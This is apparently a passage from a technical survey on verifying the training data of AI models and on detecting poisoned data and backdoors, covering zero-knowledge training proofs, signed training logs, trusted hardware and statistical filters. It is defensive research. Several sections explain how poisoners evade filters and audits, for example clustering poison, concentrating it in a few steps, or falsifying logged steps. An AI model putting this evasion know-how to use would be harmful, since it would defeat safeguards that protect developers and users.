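If the developer proves every training step from a known starting point, the proof shows that the declared data was used and that no other data was, because an undeclared batch would have changed the weights in a way that the equations don't allow. The verifier never sees the data, but the training method usually has to be public. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof effectively contains the training algorithm, which is often a trade secret.

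### What the proofs cost

Sun and colleagues proved a training step in about 0.84 seconds for a network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 64 small images and one NVIDIA A100 processor. They reached this speed by proving many steps together, in whatever order suited the hardware. Proving the computations strictly in sequence took 49 seconds per step.

If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 7 billion would need about 10 minutes per step, and 100,000 steps would take nearly two years. This is probably optimistic for pretraining, because a language model batch can contain a million tokens instead of 64 small images, and the proof has to cover the intermediate results for each token. The developer could prove steps in parallel on different machines, but would still have to pay for all the computation.

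Proving time also depends on the type of network. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove each training step on an image-recognition network of about the same size. They think proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical.

Fine-tuning is more practical to prove. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves every part of a LoRA step on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report that this takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving one step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory in total, and it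 fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the program handles one layer at a time. At these speeds, proving a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days on one processor, which some companies might accept for a medical model.

Two common methods reduce the computation that proofs need, but both weaken the guarantee. Some earlier systems prove only randomly chosen training steps, so a false step may go unnoticed. Liang and colleagues don't prove the training steps at all. In their design, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, however long the training took. Committing to the weights first prevents the developer from tuning the model to the auditor's test, but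 the proof doesn't show what data the model learned from. An unusually low error on a text may suggest that the model memorised it, but an ordinary error doesn't rule that out.

In a 2026 paper, Pierre Peigné and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge verification of frontier model training is possible. Liu and Sharma describe this as a formal sketch that would require dedicated hardware.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning and ZKPROV

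Two systems from 2025 both promise to tie a language model to its dataset, but they prove very different things.

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, by Akgül and colleagues, proves the training updates themselves. The developer commits to a dataset manifest that lists the sources, licences and processing steps, and sets quotas for how much of each source the training may use. The proof shows that the released model came from a public starting model through the declared training program, with batches drawn from the committed data. It can also hide which records were in which batch. The quotas help against an insider who secretly doubles the weight of one source in the configuration file, because the resulting batches would break the quotas.

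The reported time is 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and a customer can check the final proof in less than 200 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, which makes these figures hard to compare with others. To make the proofs practical, the system replaces some of the arithmetic with approximations, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

The proof doesn't cover the starting model's own training data. The model is public, but that data may be unknown and could contain a backdoor. The proof shows that the manifest hasn't changed, but not that its statements about sources and licences are true. It also covers only LoRA and similar methods, not pretraining.

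ZKPROV comes from Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, who wanted to avoid the cost of proving every step. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of each dataset that includes the root of a hash tree over its records. The model provider fine-tunes a base model and computes the change in each layer's weights, ΔW. A hash function turns secret values tied to the signed description into a list of numbers *v* for each layer. The provider multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results to get a binding value:

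B = ΔW₁*v*₁ + ΔW₂*v*₂ + … + ΔW*d* *v**d*

When a user asks the model a question, the provider proves four statements:

- The authority signed the description of the dataset.
- The provider calculated B correctly.
- ΔW is the difference between the new weights and the base weights.
- A hash ties the user's question and the model's answer to this description.

These statements do not establish that training on the dataset produced ΔW. Suppose honest training would change three weights by (2, −1, 3), and *v* is (4, 5, 1). Then B is 8 − 5 + 3 = 6. A provider who trained on poisoned data instead might get changes of (7, 0, −2), for which B is 28 + 0 − 2 = 26. This calculation is also correct, and the provider can prove it with the same signed description.

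Namazi and colleagues give a formal proof of security, but their definition of a forgery covers only descriptions that the authority never signed. It doesn't cover a provider who holds a genuine description but trains on other data, so their claim that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the dataset doesn't follow. The fourth statement shows only that the provider included the answer in the hash, not that the model produced it.

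Leaving out the training also makes the proof fast to generate. Namazi and colleagues report about 1.5 seconds for 32 layers on a laptop. The timings are uncertain, though, because the paper gives the same three values for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, and lists 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems. ZKPROV can show that a provider has a dataset description signed by the hospital, but a customer shouldn't accept that as proof of what the model learned from.

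### How Training Witnesses records a run

Liu and Sharma published Training Witnesses in September 2026. It keeps a signed log of the entire run and replays a small random sample of the steps while training continues. The outside verifier has to check only the log, so most of the cost falls on the developer. For each step, a program on the developer's machines goes through this sequence:

1. It records a short sketch of the current weights, a hash of the optimiser state and two kinds of fingerprint of the batch.
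2. After the step, it records the new sketch and the new hash.
3. It derives a random number from the log so far, including these entries, to decide whether to replay the step. In the tests, it replayed 1% of steps.
4. If the step is chosen, it restores the earlier weights and state, runs the declared training program on the batch and compares the results with the log.

The developer has to commit to a result before finding out whether the program will check it. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, and the program signs each entry with a key it uses only once. A verifier registers each training attempt in advance and treats an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a dishonest developer could start again whenever the program selected a false step.

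The batch fingerprints let a verifier search the log for a text. The program slides a window of *L* tokens along the data and computes

H = *t*₁*a*^(*L*−1) + *t*₂*a*^(*L*−2) + … + *t*ₗ mod *p*

for the numbered tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₗ in each window. With *L* = 3, *a* = 10 and *p* = 97, the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1 give two windows. The first is 314 mod 97 = 23, and the second is 141 mod 97 = 44. The verifier computes the same values for a suspicious document and looks for matches. If there are none, and the log is honest, the text was not in the data in that form. A paraphrase or translation would have different fingerprints, and so would a copy with one word changed in every window.

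A full cryptographic hash of the weights would be hard to use here, because tiny rounding differences between machines would change it completely. The program instead multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which shortens its rows, and records a hash of the result. If a row has the weights (5, 1, 2) and the multipliers are 1, 2 and 3, the shortened row, or sketch, is 5 + 2 + 6 = 13. Changing any one weight changes the sketch, so an attacker has to change at least two to keep it at 13, for example to (7, 0, 2). With *l* sets of random multipliers, an attacker has to change at least *l* + 1 weights in a row to keep its sketch the same.

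The sketch after one step must match the sketch before the next. If a developer trains on poisoned data between two logged steps, the weights change and the sketches no longer match, which the verifier can detect without replaying any training. The verifier can also recompute the sketch from the published weights to check that the released model matches the log.

### Overhead and trust

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. They split the largest model across two processors, and training it with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without it. By comparison, a zero-knowledge proof for LoRA causes a thousandfold slowdown. A verifier can read through the system's log on a single processor core.

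This speed depends on the verifier trusting the program that carries out the replays and signs the results, because it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and keys to make them hard to extract, and assume that a developer cannot forge its behaviour, copy the code out of it or alter it without invalidating the log. If that assumption fails, a developer can sign a completely false log that replays will not expose.

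The evidence for the assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a log that would pass the checks, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional audit and don't claim that the protection is exhaustive. An AI company with a strong reason to cheat could spend months trying. For their formal security argument, they instead assume that the program comes with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. This removes the need to hide the program's code, but the program would run more slowly.

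### Poison concentrated in a few steps

Random replay is more likely to include at least one false step when there are more of them. If the program replays each step independently with probability *p*, it skips a single false step with probability 1 − *p* and skips all of *k* false steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| False steps | Chance that all escape replay at *p* = 1% | Replay rate needed to select at least one with 99% probability |
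|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 100 | 37% | 4.5% |
| 250 | 8% | 1.8% |

Replaying 1% of training steps would probably catch an attacker who spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps, but would miss the attack 99% of the time if the documents were all in one step. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would fit into one batch of a million tokens, since they contained only 420,000. The same team found that poison works less well when many examples share a batch, so an attacker might have to use several steps, but an attack spread over 10 steps would still escape replay 90% of the time.

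Liu and Sharma intend the weight sketch to cover cases where replay alone checks too few steps. It works if the attacker adds an unlogged step, however few documents that step contains, but not if the attacker falsifies a logged one. Suppose the developer logs a clean batch, trains on a poisoned one and then lets the program record the sketch of the resulting weights. This sketch matches the start of the next step, so the log looks continuous. Only replaying the falsified step would reveal that the clean batch doesn't produce those weights.

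Even a replay might miss a careful change. It compares the sketch, the optimiser state and one weight chosen at random. If an attacker keeps the sketch and optimiser state correct and alters 1% of the weights, the replay catches the change 1% of the time. With a replay rate of 1%, the chance of catching such a step is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary training on poisoned data would usually alter the optimiser state too, so the attacker would have to edit the weights separately. Liu and Sharma tried this on a 100-million-parameter model, using an optimisation procedure to change its behaviour while preserving the sketch. The sketch detected every altered model they report.

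In their other tests, the system detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the amounts earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. These results are less reassuring than they look, because the tests spread the changes evenly over the training run, which makes *k* large and random replay most likely to catch them. A buyer worried about a deliberate backdoor should ask for a much higher replay rate, perhaps only for fine-tuning, where there are fewer steps and repeating them takes less compute. Smaller batches would also help, because an attacker would have to spread the same poison over more steps.

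### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote customer can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check which program ran. If that program hashes the training data, trains the model on it and signs both the data's root hash and the final weights, the customer has evidence of which data was and wasn't used, without seeing the data.

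Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, but note that it requires trusting the manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Researchers have also learned secrets from these environments through side channels, such as timing or power consumption. This is a particular concern because the suspected attacker is the developer, who may own the machine and have unlimited physical access to it. Renting the hardware from an independent cloud company would reduce the risk.

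The protected program must also record the right information, because hardware attestation can correctly confirm that a processor ran a training program without showing which files the program read. Akgül and colleagues therefore treat attestation as an optional supplement that confirms which code and settings were used, and rely on zero-knowledge proofs to verify the data and the updates. Hardware attestation could also strengthen Training Witnesses. Running the logging program in protected memory would protect better against a dishonest developer than disguising its code, and would require far less protected computation than moving the whole training run there.

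### Proofs about poisoned data

All of these methods compare the training with what the developer declared, so even a perfect proof can certify poisoned data, as a valid signature can. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal for checking training with hashes, acknowledges that its method guarantees only that the developer used the data provided. A zero-knowledge proof that covers every training step has the same limitation.

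An honest developer who bought Larkspur's posts after the break-in could therefore prove that the model trained on exactly the files Larkspur delivered, but someone would still have to examine the data to find the tampered posts.

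## Outlier detection on numerical representations of data

A developer who suspects Larkspur's posts but has no untouched copy to compare them with has to judge them by their content. One way is to look for statistical outliers. A program describes each record as a list of numbers, works out what is normal for records of that kind, and removes the ones furthest from normal. The numbers can be word counts, but more often they are a representation, the list of numbers a model uses internally to describe an input.

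All of these methods assume that poisoned records differ measurably from clean ones. This is plausible, because an attacker gains nothing from records that teach the model nothing unusual. But the difference may not appear in the numbers the defender measures, and an attacker who knows the method can try to hide it.

Most of the basic methods date from 2018 to 2023, when researchers tested them on small classifiers, which are models that sort images or short texts into labelled classes. Those results are now dated, and researchers have only recently begun testing the methods on large language models.

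### Distance from the average

Suppose a model describes each image with two numbers, and four clean images labelled "cat" have the representations (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3). Their average is (2, 2), and each is 1 away from it. An attacker adds a picture of a dog, also labelled "cat", with the representation (7, 2). It is 5 away from the average of the clean images, so a filter that removes the most distant records should catch it.

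But the defender doesn't know which images are clean, so the average has to include the attacker's picture, which moves it to (3, 2). The poisoned image is now 4 away and the farthest clean one is 2 away, so the filter still works. If the attacker adds four copies of the picture instead of one, the average moves to (4.5, 2). The copies are then only 2.5 away, while three of the four clean images are 3.5, 2.7 and 2.7 away, so the filter would remove a clean image first.

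If poisoned records make up a fraction *ε* of a class and lie at distance *D* from the average of the clean records, the class average moves by *εD* towards them. This shift hardly matters at 3% but can matter a lot at 30%, a share an attacker could reach in a rare class or a small fine-tuning set.

### Comparing a record with its neighbours

A nearest-neighbour check compares each record only with the *k* records most similar to it. One version removes records whose neighbours are unusually far away. Another flags a record as possibly mislabelled if most of its neighbours have a different label.

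Dahme's attack on the vehicle-sound classifier changed the label on about 26% of the truck recordings to "car". If the representation groups trucks together and the altered recordings are scattered randomly among them, at least three of a truck's five nearest neighbours will have altered labels about 11% of the time. A check that flags recordings whose label differs from that of most of their five nearest neighbours would therefore catch about 89% of the changed labels, but it would also wrongly flag about 11% of the correctly labelled trucks. The representation should come from a model not trained on the suspect labels, because Dahme's poisoned models treated almost all trucks as cars and may have grouped them with cars.

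*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a check for clean-label attacks that compares an image's label with those of its neighbours, the images with the most similar representations. In these attacks, the attacker subtly alters an image and leaves a label that looks right to a person. The altered image can have a representation typical of another class, so its neighbours' labels disagree with its own.

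An attacker can defeat both versions by placing six poisoned records close together with the same label. Each record's five nearest neighbours are then the other five poisoned records, which are close by and share its label.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned data to get past five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. Two filters measured a record's distance from its class average, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the averages of the two classes. The third measured the distance to the record's fifth-nearest neighbour. The fourth measured how badly a trained model fitted the record, and the fifth measured how far the record departed from the main patterns of variation in the data.

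The attacker could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data, and wanted to raise the classifier's overall error rate instead of planting a backdoor. The attack combined two ideas:

- Poisoned records sit in tight groups. This defeats the neighbour filter directly. It also tends to defeat the last two filters, because the model and the main patterns adapt to fit a group more readily than a single odd record.
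- An optimisation program works out which records the two average-based filters would accept, then searches among those for the ones that do most damage.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear models and a fixed filter, poison at two distinct points can do as much damage as any more varied set. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. The search for effective poison can also be fast. One version chooses a faulty model the attacker wants the defender to train, then calculates the records that would produce it. On spam data it reached an error rate of 17% in 27 seconds, while a more direct search took 286 minutes.

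| Dataset | Clean training records | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

The attacker in these tests had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the training procedure and the test set. All the models were linear, and the team ran each filter separately. Filtering worked well for the handwritten digits, where earlier research had proved that the two average-based filters limit the damage. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a filter that its designers tested only against attacks that didn't take it into account.

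### Spectral signatures

Backdoor poison has a weakness that a defender can exploit, because every poisoned record has to teach the model the same association between a trigger and a behaviour. The model may therefore shift all their representations in the same direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for that direction as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
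2. Run the records of one class through the model and save their representations *r*ᵢ from one of its later layers.
3. Subtract the class average *r̄* from each representation.
4. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
5. Give each record the score τᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned records the defender expects.
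7. Do the same for every class, then train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

For the four cats and one poisoned dog above, subtracting the average (3, 2) gives (−2, 0), (0, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (4, 0). The first number varies much more than the second, so *v* is (1, 0). The clean images score 4, 0, 1 and 1, and the poisoned one scores 16.

Measuring plain distance would also have found this image, but the spectral method works better when representations contain hundreds of numbers, because ordinary variation in each number adds to the distance. Suppose there are 512 numbers, each varying independently on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a clean image from the average is then about 512, give or take 32. A trigger that shifts the representation by 5 in one direction adds only 25, which is too little to notice. Along that direction, however,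 the poisoned image scores about 25, while an average clean image scores 1.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photos in each of ten classes. They added a small mark to 250 or 500 photos from one class, labelled them as another class and put them into the training set. In one test with 250 poisoned photos, the network misclassified 99.8% of marked test images. After filtering and retraining, it misclassified 1.0%, close to the 0.8% for a network trained without poisoned photos. In the least successful test, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned photos, but the misclassification rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

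The method discards many harmless records. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned photos removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 are clean, so the false positive rate is 7% even if the filter catches all the poison. Accuracy on ordinary photos barely changed in the tests, but removing records might do more harm in a dataset where many are rare and valuable.

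*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many devices train together without sharing their data, leaves the square out of the formula and flags only scores well above the average. This can miss poisoned examples because the sign of the direction is arbitrary, as (−1, 0) describes the same line as (1, 0). If the software returned (−1, 0), the poisoned dog would score −4 and pass, so a developer using this version should also check for scores well below the average.

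### How rare the poison can be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let *ε* be the poisoned share of a class and σ² the largest variance in any direction within either the clean or the poisoned records. The two groups are separable if the distance Δ between their averages satisfies

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/*ε*

This holds for idealised distributions. For a sample of real records, the constant 6 becomes 10 and the sample has to be large enough. The table gives the distance needed for two shares of poisoned data, the second equivalent to 250 poisoned documents in a billion.

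| Poisoned share | Distance needed, idealised | Distance needed, real sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.5σ | 31.6σ |
| 0.000025% | 4,899σ | 6,325σ |

The condition is sufficient for the method to work, but not necessary. In its idealised form, it requires the averages to be 8σ apart. A rough calculation from the figures that Tran and colleagues list for two experiments, each with 500 poisoned photos, puts the averages only about 4σ and 5.6σ apart. The filter still removed all but seven of the 1,000 poisoned photos.

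Even so, 250 documents in a billion are far too few. The poison adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)Δ² to the variance in its own direction, which is only 0.000004σ² at a distance of 4σ. The direction of greatest variation would therefore reflect something else, such as the documents' language or subject. Even if the defender knew the right direction, and clean documents followed a bell curve along it, the 250 would have to be found among about 63,000 clean documents that also lie at least 4σ from the average.

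Detection depends on the poison's share of the records analysed together. If one supplier delivered 25,000 documents, including all 250 poisoned ones, the poison would make up 1% of that delivery. A defender should therefore analyse each supplier's data separately, which requires good provenance records. This would not help against poison scattered across comments on thousands of websites.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned record can be enough to plant a backdoor in these models. In a class of 10,000 records, that record would need to be about 245σ from the average to meet the idealised condition for detection.

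### Clustering and whitening

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divide each class into two groups instead of scoring records along one direction. They take each record's representation from the model's last hidden layer, compress it to a few numbers and group the results with a standard algorithm. The algorithm returns two groups even for clean data, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison.

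One sign of poisoning is that one group is much smaller than the other, since clean classes tended to split about evenly. Another is a clear gap between the groups. The most direct test is to train a new model without the suspicious group and use it to label those records. In one experiment, the attacker had put a sticker on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. A model trained without these pictures should label them as stop signs. In tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, Chen and colleagues found that the algorithm almost always separated the poisoned records from the clean ones.

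Spectral signatures can miss poison when clean records vary more in some other direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem. Suppose clean cat photos have a variance of 100 in brightness and 1 in another direction. A trigger shifts 5% of the photos by 10 in that second direction, which raises its variance to 5.75. The spectral method would still choose brightness. SPECTRE first rescales the data so that clean records vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. The variance is then 1 in brightness and 5.75 in the other direction, so the poison stands out.

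To whiten the representations without knowing which records are clean, Hayase and colleagues use robust statistics, which are estimates that a minority of bad records cannot distort much. Ordinary whitening would include the poison in its estimate and set the variance to 1 in every direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that the poison's direction is then no easier to find than any other.

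### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

An attacker can also choose poison that the model represents like clean data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images looked like correctly labelled members of their class and did not show the trigger. The researchers specified the poisoned class for the spectral filter and set it to flag 135 of 800 images. The 800 included 100 poisoned images, but for most class pairs they tested, the filter flagged none of them. Flagging 135 at random would have caught about 17.

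In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that the problem is more fundamental than a weakness in any one filter. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photos of cats. A model trained on these photos became more likely to answer "cat" whenever it saw a hat, so the hat worked as a trigger, even though every photo was correctly labelled and showed a plausible scene. The researchers also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Because of the "tennis ball" class in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, adding a small ball to another picture can make a model answer "tennis ball".

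An attacker could produce a dataset of cats in hats identical to one from an honest photographer whose cats wore hats. A detector that sees only the data must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. It needs further information or an assumption about what clean data or backdoors look like. Reliable provenance records could supply that information by showing where the data came from.

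Every existing defence makes some assumption about the poisoned data, and an attacker can try to violate it. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean data have separable representations. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, so a larger trigger such as a hat violates their assumption. Inverse self-paced learning, a method from 2021, assumes that training on poisoned records does not improve the model's performance on clean ones.

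Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength as the change in the model's output on records with a feature when the training set gains one more such record. If *g*(*k*) is the average output after training on *k* of these records, the strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

This is a clever choice, because any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's. For each experiment, the team measured strength by training 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the data. The table shows how often models correctly classified images containing the trigger. Without a backdoor, they should be correct about 86% of the time.

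| Attack and share of the dataset poisoned | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 13% | 13% | No figure | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Correct labels, altered images, 5% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct labels, trigger only, 10% | 52% | 57% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

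Spectral signatures failed here on attacks with wrong labels, the kind that Tran and colleagues had stopped. The two studies used different networks and triggers, and the new attacks were larger. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 means 2,500 images, about a third of the class they end up in. The method's success depends on such details, which a defender can't know in advance.

The strongest-feature method did well throughout, but it clearly beat inverse self-paced learning only when the labels were correct and the attacker had added nothing but the trigger. It can also fail when there are too many poisoned records. In one experiment, training on half the data was enough to teach the model the backdoor fully, so adding poisoned records no longer changed the output, and the team had to use smaller subsets. Training 100,000 copies of a large language model is not feasible.

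### What a trusted dataset adds

A small set of records that the defender knows are clean can supply the missing information. If few cats wear hats in the trusted photos, a new batch with many cats in hats is suspicious. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that no poisoned record can be exchangeable with clean data, which means that swapping it with clean records would change the joint probability distribution. The proof does not rule out that a poisoned record could follow the same distribution as a clean one. In experiments, a practical test that used some clean data detected even subtle attacks with correct labels. It is unknown how much clean data such a test needs.

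The result is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, because trusting some of the data is itself the extra assumption. A trusted set that already contained the tennis ball shortcut would not reveal it either.

The size of the trusted set also limits how rare false alarms can be. A common kind of test compares a new record with *m* trusted ones and flags it if it is the strangest. A clean record has a 1 in *m* + 1 chance of being the strangest, so 999 trusted records give a false positive rate of 0.1%. That rate produces about 25 false alarms in a delivery of 25,000 posts, which a person could check in an afternoon, but about a million in a corpus of a billion documents.

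### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried these ideas on language models and found that separability sometimes holds. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and plotted its representations of different inputs. In the final layer, inputs with the trigger formed clusters clearly apart from normal inputs. However, these were inputs to a model that had already learned the backdoor, not rare records in a corpus.

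*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that a distance measure adjusted for the variation in each direction performed close to random guessing when the trigger was a complex property of the context instead of a simple marker. A new method, which analyses how the model's behaviour arises instead of how unusual its representations are, was close to perfect. It also detected a backdoor whose makers had trained the model to hide it from representation-based tests. Hiding a backdoor this way requires control of the training procedure, which a supplier who only provides data does not normally have.

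A backdoor can also become harder to detect as the model learns it better. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and measures detectors by AUC, the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. A spectral test reached 0.992 when the model had partly learned the backdoor, but only 0.587 when it had learned it fully, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The direction of greatest variation, which the test relies on, now separated the two correct answers from each other instead of separating triggered inputs from clean ones. A different probe reached 0.985, so the representations still contained the information needed to detect triggered inputs.

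More poison doesn't always make detection easier either. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the scores of the two methods and tests them on medical images and a non-medical benchmark. On the medical images, the combination beat spectral signatures alone at every poisoning rate, but the researchers could not show that it beat clustering alone. On the non-medical benchmark, the backdoor worked almost perfectly at the highest poisoning rate, but both methods failed, so combining them could help little. The researchers tentatively explain why clustering failed but have no explanation for the failure of spectral signatures.

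A detector for coding models has to work when little of the training data is poisoned. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a 1% poisoning rate. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data for language models using gradients (the adjustments each example would make to the model) instead of representations.

For now, these methods seem most useful for fine-tuning data and individual deliveries, where poison could make up a percent or more, and they are much less promising for a whole pretraining corpus. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose about software, which a representation may well place among thousands of harmless notes. Filters and language-model judges that read the text itself may do better on such documents.

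### Training on separate parts

A developer can also limit the effect of poison without trying to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on that record's content, so adding a record never moves another record to a different part.

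Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 31 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other answers. If an attacker adds one poisoned record, it goes into one part and affects one model. At worst, that model switches from "cat" to "dog", and the lead shrinks by two votes, from 19 to 17. Nine poisoned records can change nine votes and leave "cat" ahead by 22 to 21. A tenth could make "dog" the winner. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result is safe against

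*ρ* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2, rounded down

poisoned records, with one vote taken off the lead first if a tie would go to the runner-up. Deleting a record counts the same as adding one. Altering a record counts as two changes, because it may remove the old version from one part and add the new version to another.

This guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. Clustering the poison or choosing which parts it goes into does not help the attacker, because the calculation already assumes that each poisoned record corrupts a different model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not have fooled the models without any poison. It also describes variants such as bagging, in which each model trains on a random sample and the guarantee is only probabilistic.

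Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured how many added or deleted records the vote could tolerate for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Records tolerated for half the test images | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
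| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 1,000 | None | 44.5% |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so thousands of small models still agree. The photos in CIFAR-10 are harder. With 250 models, each learned from only about 200 photos and was right 35% of the time, so the votes were too scattered to give large margins. For comparison, Tran and colleagues' single network was about 92% accurate on the same dataset. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant that lets every model learn from all the unlabelled images does much better. With 1,000 models, it tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and was 89% accurate.

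Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data scales poorly to large language models. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models even if they all agree. Splitting the 260-billion-token corpus of Souly and colleagues 500 ways leaves 520 million tokens for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full corpus is enough for one with 13 billion. The developer could train 500 full-size models on these small parts with about as much computation as one ordinary run, but each would learn from very little text, and answering a question would require running all 500.

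Language models also choose each word from tens of thousands of possibilities, often with several good options, so the votes would rarely be close to unanimous. A whole answer would be guaranteed only if every word in it won by a large enough margin.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean records to learn, a training set of *N* records can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If this is true, tasks that need little data are much easier to protect, and partition training is within a constant factor of the best possible result when the learning method uses data as efficiently as possible.

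Some parts of a data pipeline are tasks of this kind. The model that scores documents for quality, for example, is usually a small classifier. A developer could train 50 scoring models on separate parts of the labelled examples and let them vote on each document. If the developer assigned the examples to parts by supplier, a break-in at Larkspur would change at most one vote, however many examples the intruder altered. However, models trained on different suppliers' data would probably agree less often.

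## Screening text for language models

Web text passes through several filters before training, including a model that scores documents for quality. Developers built these filters to remove junk, such as spam, navigation menus and pages in the wrong language, but the filters also catch some poison by accident. Developers can add checks specifically for poison, including a language model that reads every record.

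### Filters designed to remove junk

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the planted comments had to get through three groups of filters from the Dolma 3 corpus:

1. Simple rules reject pages from blocked addresses and documents with too many symbols, too much repetition, or unusual document or word lengths. They kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments.
2. Language filters keep a document if a classifier considers it more than 65% likely to be English and it contains at least two very common words, such as "the". They kept 40.4% of the remaining pages.
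3. A quality classifier gives each document a score, and the score it needs depends on its topic. This kept 47.1% of the pages that were left.

Multiplying the three figures gives the 5.5% survival rate. None of these filters checks whether a claim is true or an instruction is malicious.

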